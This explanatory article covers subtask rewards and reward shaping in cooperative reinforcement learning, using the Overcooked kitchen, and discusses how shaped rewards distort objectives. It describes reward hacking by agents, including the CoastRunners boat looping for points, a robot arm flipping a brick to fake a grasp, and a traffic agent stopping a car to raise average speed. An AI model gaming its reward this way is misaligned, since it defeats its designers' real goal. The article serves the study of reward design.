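# Partial credit for subtasks in long cooperative tasks, and how it can distort the final objective

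## Why agents are given credit for subtasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In many tasks the main reward comes only after a long chain of steps, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for the steps in between. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. A reward for one intermediate step is a subtask reward, and the total the agents collect from these rewards in one attempt is their partial credit, whether or not they finish the task. The technique is common where several agents have to work together, but a known risk is that the extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best, so that the agents gather partial credit and neglect the goal.

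### A kitchen with two cooks

A simulated kitchen is one of the most popular test tasks for cooperating agents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* because they wanted a task in which coordination is hard. Two cooks move around a small grid of tiles. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups, and each cook can hold one at a time. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps while it cooks. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area, and both cooks receive 20 points. They repeat this for 400 time steps, and Carroll and colleagues scored each pair on the points it earned in that time.

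At every time step a cook can move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile the cook is facing. For example, a cook who interacts with a pot while holding an onion drops the onion in. The original task has five floor plans, including Cramped Room, where the cooks easily collide, and Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone. *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced a software library for training teams of agents, reproduces all five, and many later studies use that version.

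In reinforcement learning, a state is a full description of the environment at one time step. In this kitchen, that includes where the cooks stand, what they hold, how many onions are in each pot, and how long the soup has been cooking. An action is one of the six options. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions based on what it observes, and in the standard version each cook observes the whole kitchen. A reward is a number that an agent receives after an action. An episode is one run of the task, here 400 time steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

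Many designers count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps into the future by γ*ᵗ*, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1:

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, train their cooks with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. When the first onion goes into the pot, a 20-point delivery 50 steps later is therefore worth 20 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 12 points.

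Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. Algorithms differ, but a common family works roughly like this. The agents run their current policy for a batch of steps. For each action, the algorithm compares the return that followed with an estimate of the expected return from that state. It then makes the action more likely if the return was above the estimate and less likely if it was below. The agents run the adjusted policy, and the cycle repeats for millions of steps.

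### Why a single reward at the end teaches slowly

The 20 points for a delivered soup are the final reward, which is given for completing the whole task and defines the objective. Many papers call it the sparse reward or the task reward. A designer who uses only this reward can be sure of rewarding the right thing. But if no soup is ever delivered, every episode returns zero. Under the update rule just described, all actions then count as equally good, and the algorithm has nothing to adjust.

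Untrained cooks might take a very long time to deliver a soup by accident. If a job has *n* steps and each happens by chance with probability *p* when its turn comes, the whole job gets done with probability *pⁿ*. A soup takes five steps (one for each of three onions put into the pot, one to put the soup into a dish, and one to take the dish to the serving area). If *p* is 0.1, the probability of delivering a soup is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one success in 100,000 attempts. If fetching an empty dish counts as a sixth step, it is one in a million.

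This calculation simplifies the real task. The steps are not equally hard, and they are not independent, since a cook who has just dropped an onion into the pot is already standing next to it. A failed step seldom ruins the attempt, because an onion left on a counter can be used later. Two cooks with 400 time steps also get many tries in one episode. These differences make an accidental soup more likely than the formula implies, but one lucky delivery is rarely enough to learn from. For both reasons, the figure of 100,000 is not a forecast. Real tasks still resemble the formula in that each additional step cuts the chance of success by a large factor.

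Subtask rewards avoid that multiplication by letting the cooks learn each step separately. In the simplified example, the reward for the first onion arrives after about ten attempts on average. If the cooks could master each step after being rewarded for it once, they would need about ten attempts for each of the five steps, or 50 in all, instead of 100,000. No real algorithm learns a step from a single reward, but one could take many times more than 50 attempts and still need far fewer than 100,000.

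Experiments with only the final reward have had more mixed results than the arithmetic suggests. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran eleven algorithms on the kitchen without subtask rewards. In Cramped Room, after 40 million time steps, five of the eleven scored zero. Three others scored 280 points or more per episode, or at least fourteen soups at 20 points each. Two more scored in between, but their results varied so widely across repeated runs that some runs had probably learned the task while others never got started. We would expect this variation if learning depends heavily on whether a run happens to make its first few soups. A final reward can therefore be enough in an easy kitchen with the right algorithm.

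But on Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to circulate between opposite corners without blocking each other, no algorithm averaged more than 0.13 points per episode after 100 million time steps, or about one soup in 150 episodes. By contrast, Kang and colleagues trained cooks on that floor plan with subtask rewards, and their simplest baseline averaged a return of 287 after 30 million steps. The two studies used different code and different networks, so we cannot attribute all of the difference to the subtask rewards.

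### What the cooks are paid for

Carroll and colleagues already shaped the reward in 2019, "in order to speed up training". They paid for placing an onion in the pot, for picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and for picking up the soup, and reduced these payments to zero as training went on. The amounts now in common use come with the JaxMARL version. Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, a study of reward functions written by a language model, lists them, and they add up as follows for one delivered soup:

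| Event | Times per soup | Points each | Total | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient placed in the pot | 3 | 3 | 9 | the cook who places it |
| Dish picked up when one is needed | 1 | 3 | 3 | the cook who picks it up |
| Cooked soup picked up | 1 | 5 | 5 | the cook who picks it up |
| **Partial credit** | | | **17** | |
| Soup delivered (final reward) | 1 | 20 | 20 | both cooks |

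A delivered soup thus earns 17 points of partial credit and 20 points of final reward. Of these 37 points, 46 percent come before the soup is served. A discount factor raises this share slightly because the partial credit arrives earlier.

The task itself doesn't determine these amounts. In the kitchen of *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that process both images and text, each of the same three events is worth 2 points and a delivery is worth 10, so a soup earns 10 points in partial credit and 10 for delivery. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses tomatoes instead of onions and gives 1 point for each tomato in the pot, "to scaffold learning", and 20 for the soup. Its partial credit totals 3 points, less than a sixth of the final reward. All three designs have the same goal but differ widely in how much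 of the score a pair of cooks can earn without reaching it.

### Which action, and which cook

Suppose the cooks deliver a soup at time step 300. By then the two of them have taken 600 actions, and the 20 points come after all 600. The learning algorithm still has to work out which actions deserve the credit, which is the problem of credit assignment. In a cooperative task, credit for a joint outcome must be divided both among the agents and among their individual decisions. According to Urgun, a reward function implicitly determines both divisions.

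A single agent would also face the problem of assigning credit over time. The third onion was essential, but it went into the pot at least 20 steps before the soup was ready, and in between the cooks may have wandered about or picked up a dish and put it down again. The final reward follows the useful and useless actions alike. Over enough episodes, the credit given to useless actions averages out, because soups arrive just as often without them. Longer delays require more episodes.

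Assigning credit between agents is a problem because the 20 points are a team reward, which every agent receives in full, whoever earned it. If one cook makes the soup while the other walks into a wall, both receive 20, and the training update makes walking into the wall a little more likely. Carroll and colleagues suspected a similar problem in one of their experiments, where training had gone poorly on one floor plan and the resulting agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

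Subtask rewards like JaxMARL's help with both parts because they arrive at the moment of the useful action and go only to the cook who performed it. In the example with the wall, the working cook now collects 37 points and the idle one still collects 20. But these rewards can leave some useful actions unrewarded. In the Counter Circuit floor plan, a good team passes onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it. The 3 points go to the cook who drops the onion into the pot, and the cook who passed it gets nothing for the pass.

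### From pigeons to programs

Rewarding steps toward a goal is older than machine learning, and so is the word "shaping", which the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced for a way of training animals. In his best-known example, from a 1953 book, the trainer wants a pigeon to touch a particular spot with its beak. Skinner's reason for not waiting to reward the complete response was the same as in the arithmetic above, that its original probability is very low and may be zero. The trainer instead gives food first when the bird turns slightly toward the spot, then only when it moves toward the spot, then only when it brings its head forward, and finally only when its beak makes contact.

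The method sometimes failed even with animals. Two of Skinner's students, Marian and Keller Breland, tried to train a pig and a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for food. Instead, the pig began rooting its coin into the ground, and the raccoon rubbed its coins together.

Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted both the idea of shaping and the word. Kang and colleagues' account of reward design in the field goes back to work published in 1999 by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, on added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. Skinner's trainer stops feeding the bird for turning once it turns reliably, so by the end the bird is fed only for the complete act. Reinforcement learning has not always kept this part of the procedure. The designer of a program usually sets all the rewards before training starts. Some designers do phase them out, as Carroll and colleagues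 did, but in Urgun's experiments a cook earns the same 3 points for an onion at the end of training as at the start.

### Trained on one score, judged on another

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the usual recipe for a shaped reward as a formula:

*R* = final reward + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ

Each *f* stands for something the designer wants to encourage, such as an ingredient going into a pot, and its weight *w* is the number of points it is worth. Weights of 3, 3 and 5 on the three kitchen events give the table above. The return computed from *R*, which includes both the final reward and the added rewards, is called the shaped return.

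Designers train the agents on the shaped return. They judge them on the final reward.

Urgun, for instance, measures performance by deliveries alone, regardless of what the agents were rewarded for in training. The difference between the shaped score, which includes partial credit, and the final reward does no harm as long as agents that earn more partial credit also deliver more soup. Powell and colleagues report both scores for four ways of choosing the weights, testing the trained agents with unfamiliar partners. In one of their three kitchens, the two scores rank the methods differently. The agents with the highest shaped score, 146, had the lowest final reward, 47. Agents trained on randomly chosen weights had a shaped score of only 94 but a slightly higher final reward, 49. Because the partners were unfamiliar with each other, poor teamwork may explain this result as well as the pursuit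 of partial credit does. In the other two kitchens, the same method came first on both scores.

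## How credit for subtasks can change what agents learn

Cooks can earn a high shaped return and still deliver little soup for two different reasons. Sometimes the added rewards make another behaviour score highest, so even a perfect learner would neglect the soup. This is a distortion, a change in which policies score best that comes at the expense of the final objective. In other cases, making soup still scores highest, but training gets stuck on a worse policy. Either way, an observer sees cooks busy with onions and dishes while the serving area stays empty. A designer needs to know which reason applies in order to fix the problem.

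### Repeating a subtask

The simplest distortion is a loop. Suppose one cook does all the work while its partner stands aside, and a soup takes 40 time steps. If we multiply the standard subtask rewards by a common weight *w*, the soup earns 20 points for delivery and 17*w* in partial credit. Now suppose the designer forgot to require that a dish be needed, and pays for every dish the cook picks up. The cook can take a dish, put it back and take it again. One round takes 4 steps and earns 3*w*. These timings are invented, but they make the comparison easy. In an episode of 400 steps the cook has time for ten soups or 100 rounds with the dish:

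| Weight *w* | Ten soups (200 + 170*w*) | 100 dish loops (300*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 285 | 150 |
| 1 | 370 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 455 | 450 |
| 2 | 540 | 600 |

The two columns are equal when 200 + 170*w* = 300*w*, which gives a weight of about 1.54. Above that weight, looping earns more than making soup. In general, looping is more rewarding when it earns more points per time step than the whole task, so a small reward is enough if the loop is short. At the standard weight of 1, a dish earns about 8 percent as much as a soup and takes 10 percent of the time, so making soup earns more, but not by much.

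Discounting narrows the margin because the loop earns reward from the first few steps, while the 20 points for a soup arrive at the end of each 40 steps. Suppose the onions go in at steps 5, 10 and 15, and the cook takes a dish at step 30 and the soup at step 36. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop then gives the higher discounted return once the weight exceeds about 1.3.

Even below the threshold, the cook can raise the shaped return by playing with dishes whenever it would otherwise wait, for example while a soup cooks. This does not reduce the number of soups delivered, so two pairs of cooks with the same deliveries can have different scores.

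In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward when it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

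Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle's problem to a few states in a row. The agent loses 1 point for every move, gains an extra 3 for a move in the right direction, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Moving forward and then back leaves it 1 point better off. The example has no discounting, so an agent with enough time can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal, however large the goal's finite reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever would be worth only about 51 points, so reaching a goal a few moves away would be better. Discounting helps here, where reaching the goal ends the task, but it hurts in the kitchen, where the cooks can keep making soup until time runs out.

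*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives another common example from soccer, in which an agent rewarded for making contact with the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known "bugs" of reward shaping to rewards that are not based on a potential, a number assigned to each state to measure how much progress it represents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that some earlier shaping rewards for teams could also have let agents gain reward by repeating cycles. Two agents pursuing the same reward can also duplicate each other's work.

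OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, which an agent learned in *CoastRunners*, a video game in which players are meant to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

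OpenAI did not add any rewards to the boat game, though DeepMind (2020) later used it as an example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy. OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing, but the score did not directly reward progress around the course. The agent's return consisted entirely of partial credit. The equivalent in the kitchen would be to give points for onions and dishes but leave out the 20 points for delivery.

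### Putting off the finish

Even without loops, an agent can collect more partial credit than the task requires. If it earns a reward at every step for being close to the goal, it may earn the most by staying close and never arriving.

Suppose the designer pays a cook *r* points for each time step it stands beside the serving area with a soup. If it stands there forever, the discounted total is

*r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − γ)

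Delivering the soup earns a single reward *R*, and we assume for now that it also ends the task. Waiting is the better policy when *r* / (1 − γ) is greater than *R*. With γ = 0.99, *r* = 0.5 and *R* = 20, waiting is worth 50 points and delivering is worth 20.

Waiting a single step is also worthwhile. The cook gains 0.5 points and loses only 0.2, because the 20 points for delivery are worth 19.8 one step later. The same calculation applies at the next step, so in an episode with a time limit, the best policy is to hold the soup until the last moment at which the cook can still deliver it. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the per-step reward below 0.2 points. Without discounting, the cook loses nothing by waiting until time runs out, so any per-step reward would encourage it to delay.

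But the cooks keep making soups, so a cook who holds on to a soup also delays every later one. With the 40-step timetable from the discounted example, a weight of 1 and a long episode, each step of waiting loses about 1 point instead of 0.2. A bonus of 0.5 would then do no harm. The danger is greater in tasks that end on success, such as finding the way out of a maze.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found something similar in *Riverraid*, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Some agents survived by exploiting a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. Pan and colleagues also cite an older experiment with *Pong*, in which an agent learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning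 the point.

A subtask reward can also delay completion if it stops too early. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. While designing the rewards, they found an agent that did not stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

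Whether this was a distortion depends on the size of the rewards. In Popov and colleagues' final reward function, the arm earns 0.25 points per step for a grasped brick and 1 point per step for a stacked one. If stacking meant ten steps without any reward, the arm would make up the loss within four steps of finishing. Holding on to the brick would then be a mistake by the agent rather than the best policy. Popov and colleagues do not give the rewards in use when they saw the failure.

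### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

The same robot arm produced a stranger failure. Popov and colleagues detected a grasp by checking whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which should be possible only if the arm is holding it. In one version of the reward, the program calculated this height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Flipping presumably raised the reference point far enough to count as a grasp, although the brick was still on the table.

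That was a programming error, but a correct rule can have the same effect. Popov and colleagues also found that the rewards for reaching and grasping sometimes led the arm to grasp the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking. The arm really was holding the brick, so it earned the reward for grasping, even though its grip made the next subtask harder.

An agent gains from a substitute like this when the extra credit, or the time it saves, is worth more than the later rewards it gives up. Suppose a designer wants a dish to be ready when the soup is, and gives a cook 3 points per soup for standing beside the pot with a dish. In a narrow kitchen such as Cramped Room, the cook may block its partner's way to the pot. If the pair loses one delivery in ten as a result, its final reward falls by an average of 2 points per soup. The cook still gains a net 1 point per soup, or half a point if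 we also subtract the lost 5-point credits for picking up soup.

Early in training, an agent rarely finishes the task and so rarely gets the final reward. Completing a subtask in a way that doesn't help finish the task then earns as much as completing it in a useful way, and the agent learns whichever is easier. If it learns the useless way, it may have to unlearn it later, and it might not manage to.

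### Settling for a partial result

An agent can also get stuck even when the rewards rank the policies correctly. Popov and colleagues' main experiment on rewards illustrates this well because they later kept the same rewards and changed something else.

One study compared four reward functions for training a robot arm to stack one brick on another. With only a reward for completing the stack, the arm learned nothing. Adding a reward for grasping the first brick taught it to grasp, but very slowly. Adding another for getting close to the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still did not learn to stack. The arm learned the full task only when the reward also increased as the first brick got closer to the second.

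The arm that stopped at grasping had never learned to stack the bricks, even though the shaped return favoured stacking by a wide margin. An episode lasts 150 steps, so holding the brick throughout would earn at most 37.5 points. According to Popov and colleagues, policies that average more than 100 points stack the bricks reliably.

Popov and colleagues then changed where the episodes began. Sometimes the arm started with the brick already in its gripper, so it could practise stacking without grasping first. With the same rewards for grasping and stacking as before, some of the trained agents solved the full task. In another experiment, they used only the final reward and started episodes at random points along the path of an agent that could already stack. The agent learned the task within a million time steps in every run. The earlier agents had therefore failed because they didn't find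 the best policy under their rewards, which would have solved the full task.

The dish loop can trap a cook in the same way even at a weight of 1, where making soup quickly gives the highest shaped return. The loop earns 0.75 points per step. A soup earns 37 points, so the cook has to finish one within about 49 steps to do better. A cook that has only just learned the recipe and needs 80 steps earns 0.46 points per step. Training will tend to push it towards the dishes, although with practice it could make a soup in 40 steps and earn 0.93 points per step.

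One way to tell whether agents have failed to find the full task or the rewards have distorted the objective is to write a simple program that completes the whole task and compare its shaped return with that of the trained agents. If the program scores higher, completing the task still earns more reward, and the agents have failed to learn how. Easier starting positions or more exploration may help. If the trained agents score higher than even a good program while achieving less of the final objective, the rewards are at fault, and a better learning algorithm will only reinforce the wrong behaviour. The comparison should cover many episodes, since a sure partial result can score higher on average than a risky attempt at the whole task.

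### A formal account of reward hacking

Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent does well on an imperfect reward and badly on the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. They call the imperfect reward the proxy. In the kitchen, the proxy is the shaped reward and the true reward is the final reward. The two are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

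*J*(A) < *J*(B) under the true reward, and *J*(A) > *J*(B) under the proxy,

where *J* is a policy's expected return. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable, and an increase in the proxy return can never mean a decrease in the true return. Ties are allowed: the proxy may rate two policies as equal although one of them is truly better.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Equal credit for every room can also favor the worse outcome. When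 the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the owner and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the robot scores more by cleaning the first two than by cleaning only the third, although the third is worth more to the owner than the other two together.

By this definition, the standard kitchen rewards are hackable even without a loop. A pair of cooks that makes and delivers five soups gets a final reward of 100 and a shaped return of 185, if we count each delivery once. A pair that makes seven soups, delivers four and leaves three on the counter gets a final reward of 80 but a shaped return of 4 × 37 + 3 × 17 = 199.

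Skalse and colleagues' main theorem suggests that a designer can't easily avoid this by choosing the weights more carefully. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order or if one of them rates all policies as equal.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The weights are the rewards for those states and actions. If we treat these discounted counts as coordinates, each reward function has one direction in which its return rises fastest. When two reward functions have different directions, there is always a small step that raises one return and lowers the other. An agent can take that step by slightly changing the probabilities of its actions.

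Skalse and colleagues also show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

The theorem implies that if subtask rewards change the ranking of policies at all, they will put some pair of policies in the wrong order. It still allows added rewards that do not change the ranking, and potential-based shaping is one way to construct them. The best policy can also stay the same when the ranking changes. At a weight of 1, our cook still does best to make ten soups, even though the five-soup and seven-soup pairs come out in the wrong order. Training would probably not stop at a policy that leaves three soups on the counter, because the cooks could deliver them in a few more steps and earn another 60 points.

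Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and note that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely an agent is to find those policies. A policy that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward counts just as much as the reverse, though an agent is unlikely to find such a policy if it is complicated.

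The theorem also assumes a single agent. It applies to a cook whose partner follows a fixed policy, because the partner is then part of the environment. When both cooks learn and choose their actions independently, the possible pairs of policies do not include every small step that the proof requires.

A second theorem is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues claim that for any finite set of policies, there is a proxy that is unhackable without ranking all the policies in the same order as the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked: the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. If they did, any reward function that distinguished between any of the policies could only rank them in one order or its reverse. The finite case includes the set of all policies without randomness, but learning agents usually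 act partly at random. The theorem also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so a designer's list of onions and dishes may not be one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would notice. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy under which the proxy and true reward were correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues' version. If cooks who used to deliver five soups deliver three after training on the shaped reward, they have hacked it. The five-soup and seven-soup pairs alone are not enough to show reward hacking under this definition.

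However, this definition needs a base policy that sometimes succeeds. If the base is a pair of untrained cooks that never deliver a soup, the final reward is always zero, so no correlation exists and no trained agent can do worse. A cook that spends every episode with the dishes would therefore not count as hacking. To use the definition, a designer has to find a better base, such as a simple hand-written program or recordings of human players.

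### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

Whether agents exploit a flawed reward depends partly on how capable they are. In an early attempt to measure this, Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose monitoring and *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each flawed reward and evaluated them on the true one. They measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

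In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell. Four of those five had what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, where the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. In one of these four, some cars on a motorway drive like humans, and the agent controls a car trying to join from a side road. The true objective includes short travel times, but the flawed reward is based on average speed instead. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the side road, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but left the passengers in the stopped car unable to continue their journey.

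Designers could not have reliably detected the problem by checking whether the flawed and true rewards were correlated. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in most cases, including some in which agents went on to exploit the difference between the two rewards. In a *Riverraid* experiment that varied the length of training, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward then declined as training on the flawed one continued, so a designer who checked only the early results would have seen nothing wrong.

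None of the nine flawed rewards gave credit for subtasks in a cooperative task, but some come closer than others. In four of them, the flawed reward had the right components but the wrong weights, and the true reward fell in only one of these four. In the other five, the flawed reward measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the setting, and the true reward fell in four. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that rewarding the wrong event may be more dangerous than rewarding the right one somewhat too much.

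Greater capability does not always make the problem worse. It did in the traffic simulation because agents with small networks did not discover the trick of stopping the car. The dish loop, however, is easy to discover, while making soup is hard. At a weight of 1, a slow cook earns more from the loop and a fast cook earns more from soup, so better agents would be less likely to use the loop. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their *Riverraid* agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting. Apart from the few that exploited the bug, agents with larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their score in the actual game.

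## Choosing the subtasks and the conditions for paying them

A designer can catch many of these failures on paper, before training any agents. The designer first states the final objective in measurable terms and checks whether the agents need partial credit at all. If they do, the designer lists candidate subtasks and tests each one.

### From the objective to a list

The objective has to be something a program can count. In the original kitchen, it can be the number of soups delivered in 400 time steps. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added a floor plan called Distant Tomato, where the cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but a soup containing both is worth nothing. Counting every soup delivered there would reward mixed soups, so the objective has to count only soups that match an order.

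Next, the designer runs untrained agents and counts how often they succeed. If they never succeed in *N* episodes, the true rate is below about 3/*N* with 95 percent confidence, by a common rule of thumb. For example, 3,000 episodes without a soup suggest a rate below one in 1,000. Yu and colleagues trained their first cooks for 25,000 episodes (10 million time steps). In that many episodes, untrained cooks would deliver a soup about 25 times if their success rate were one in 1,000, and probably never if it were one in a million. Whether 25 successes are enough to learn from depends on the algorithm, so a short training run with only the final reward is a better test. Some algorithms learned Cramped Room from that reward alone.

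The check is worthwhile because a badly designed bonus can be worse than none. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, asked ten people to name two subgoals each for an agent navigating four connected rooms. In the simplest scheme they tried, the agent gained a small bonus on entering a subgoal and lost it on leaving. Without any bonus, the agent needed 54 episodes on average to get its route below 50 steps. With the bonus it needed 376, although the runs varied enormously. An agent that had not yet found the goal probably lost less by staying on the subgoal than by moving on.

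The designer can list the subtasks by going through one successful attempt and writing down each event that makes the next one possible. If agents have already completed the task, a program can also infer milestones from their successful runs. Yu and colleagues' list for the kitchen includes picking up and putting down every kind of object, placing ingredients in a pot and delivering soup. In the kitchens that serve only onion soup, they reward just three of these events: placing an onion, taking a dish and taking a cooked soup.

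### Testing each candidate

A subtask is safest to reward if every good solution includes it. For example, nobody can serve a soup without filling a pot. If a good solution can skip the subtask, rewarding it steers the agents towards other solutions. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), a theoretical study, distinguishes tasks with a single path, where the agent must visit all the intermediate states in a certain order, from tasks with several paths. People do not always see the alternatives. Okudo and Yamada's participants put almost all their subgoals for the four-rooms task in the two rooms on the right, along one route. For a task in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target, five other participants all named the same two steps, reaching the object and grasping it.

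Okudo and Yamada also tried subgoals chosen at random, with a form of reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. In the four rooms, random subgoals worked almost as well as human ones, probably because about 65 percent of them lay on a best route. For the robot arm, none of the random subgoals lay on a best route, and the arm needed 175 rounds of training to succeed 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 rounds with human subgoals and 110 with no subgoals. The difference between random and human subgoals was statistically significant, but the difference between random subgoals and none was not.

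A program must also be able to check that the agent has completed the subtask. This is easy in a simulated kitchen, where the program can read the contents of every pot. It is harder for a robot. Popov and colleagues found that their arm earned the grasping reward by flipping a brick over.

The designer should then ask whether an agent can undo the subtask and repeat it, as in the dish loop. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards* calls an intermediate state "one-way" if the agent cannot revisit it within an episode, and notes that designers often get the same effect by rewarding each subtask only once. *Google Research Football* (2019), which introduced a football simulator for training agents, divides the opponent's half into ten regions and gives a team 0.1 points the first time it has the ball in each region during an episode. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement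 Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of reward. In the kitchen, the cooks are supposed to make many soups, so the limit has to apply to each soup rather than to the whole episode.

Finally, finishing a subtask quickly can interfere with later subtasks. Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, give the example of a robot that has to cut a cake. If the robot learns to pick up the knife as a separate skill, it may learn to hold the knife by the blade.

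Applied to the kitchen with onion soup, the four tests give these answers:

| Candidate | In every good solution? | Can a program check it? | Can a cook repeat it for the same soup? | Can haste spoil later steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion taken from the dispenser | yes | yes | yes, by putting it down and taking another | yes, if the cook now needs a free hand for a dish |
| Onion placed in the pot | yes | yes | no, the pot holds three and they stay there | no, unless recipes can mix |
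| Dish taken from the dispenser | yes | yes | yes | yes, a cook holding a dish cannot carry onions |
| Cooked soup taken from the pot | yes | yes | no, the pot is then empty | hardly |
| Onion passed across a counter | only on some floor plans | yes, if the program tracks each onion | yes, by passing it back | yes, if onions fill the counter |

Designers usually reward three events, and only taking a dish needs an extra condition here. If the kitchen has more than one recipe, placing an ingredient needs one too.

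### Conditions on dishes and ingredients

Carroll and colleagues rewarded taking a dish only while a soup was cooking. Yu and colleagues later defined a stricter event, the useful dish pickup. Taking a dish is useful only if no dish is lying on a counter and the cooks are holding fewer dishes than there are soups, finished or not. Their reward table lists the event only as taking a dish from the dispenser, for 3 points.

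Suppose one soup is cooking. The first dish a cook takes counts as useful. If the cook puts it on a counter and takes another, the second does not count because the first is still there. If the partner takes a dish while the cook holds the first, that does not count either, because one soup needs only one dish. The condition therefore prevents the dish loop and keeps both cooks from earning credit for the same job. But it prevents the loop only because the cooks can put an unused dish nowhere except on a counter. If they could return dishes to the dispenser, the loop would work again whenever a soup was under way, and the designer would have to limit the number of dish rewards per soup instead.

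To write this condition, the designer must know that each soup takes exactly one dish, and the program must track both cooks' hands, every counter and every pot. The condition also withholds credit for some sensible behaviour. A cook who sets out dishes for the next three soups earns credit for at most one dish.

Ingredients require more knowledge. For each pot, Yu and colleagues consider the most valuable order that the cooks could still complete with what is already in it. They then sort placements by how this value changes:

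- A placement is *valid* if the cooks can still complete an order that earns points.
- It is *optimal* if the value has not fallen.
- It is *catastrophic* if the value has fallen from a positive number to zero.
- It is *useless* if the value was already zero.

The first three placements below follow from these definitions in Distant Tomato, where either kind of soup earns 20 points. The fourth shows how a placement can be valid without being optimal, using invented point values of 30 for a soup of three tomatoes and 20 for a soup of one onion and two tomatoes.

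| Placement | Value before | Value after | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion into an empty pot | 20 | 20 | valid and optimal |
| Tomato into a pot with one onion | 20 | 0 | catastrophic |
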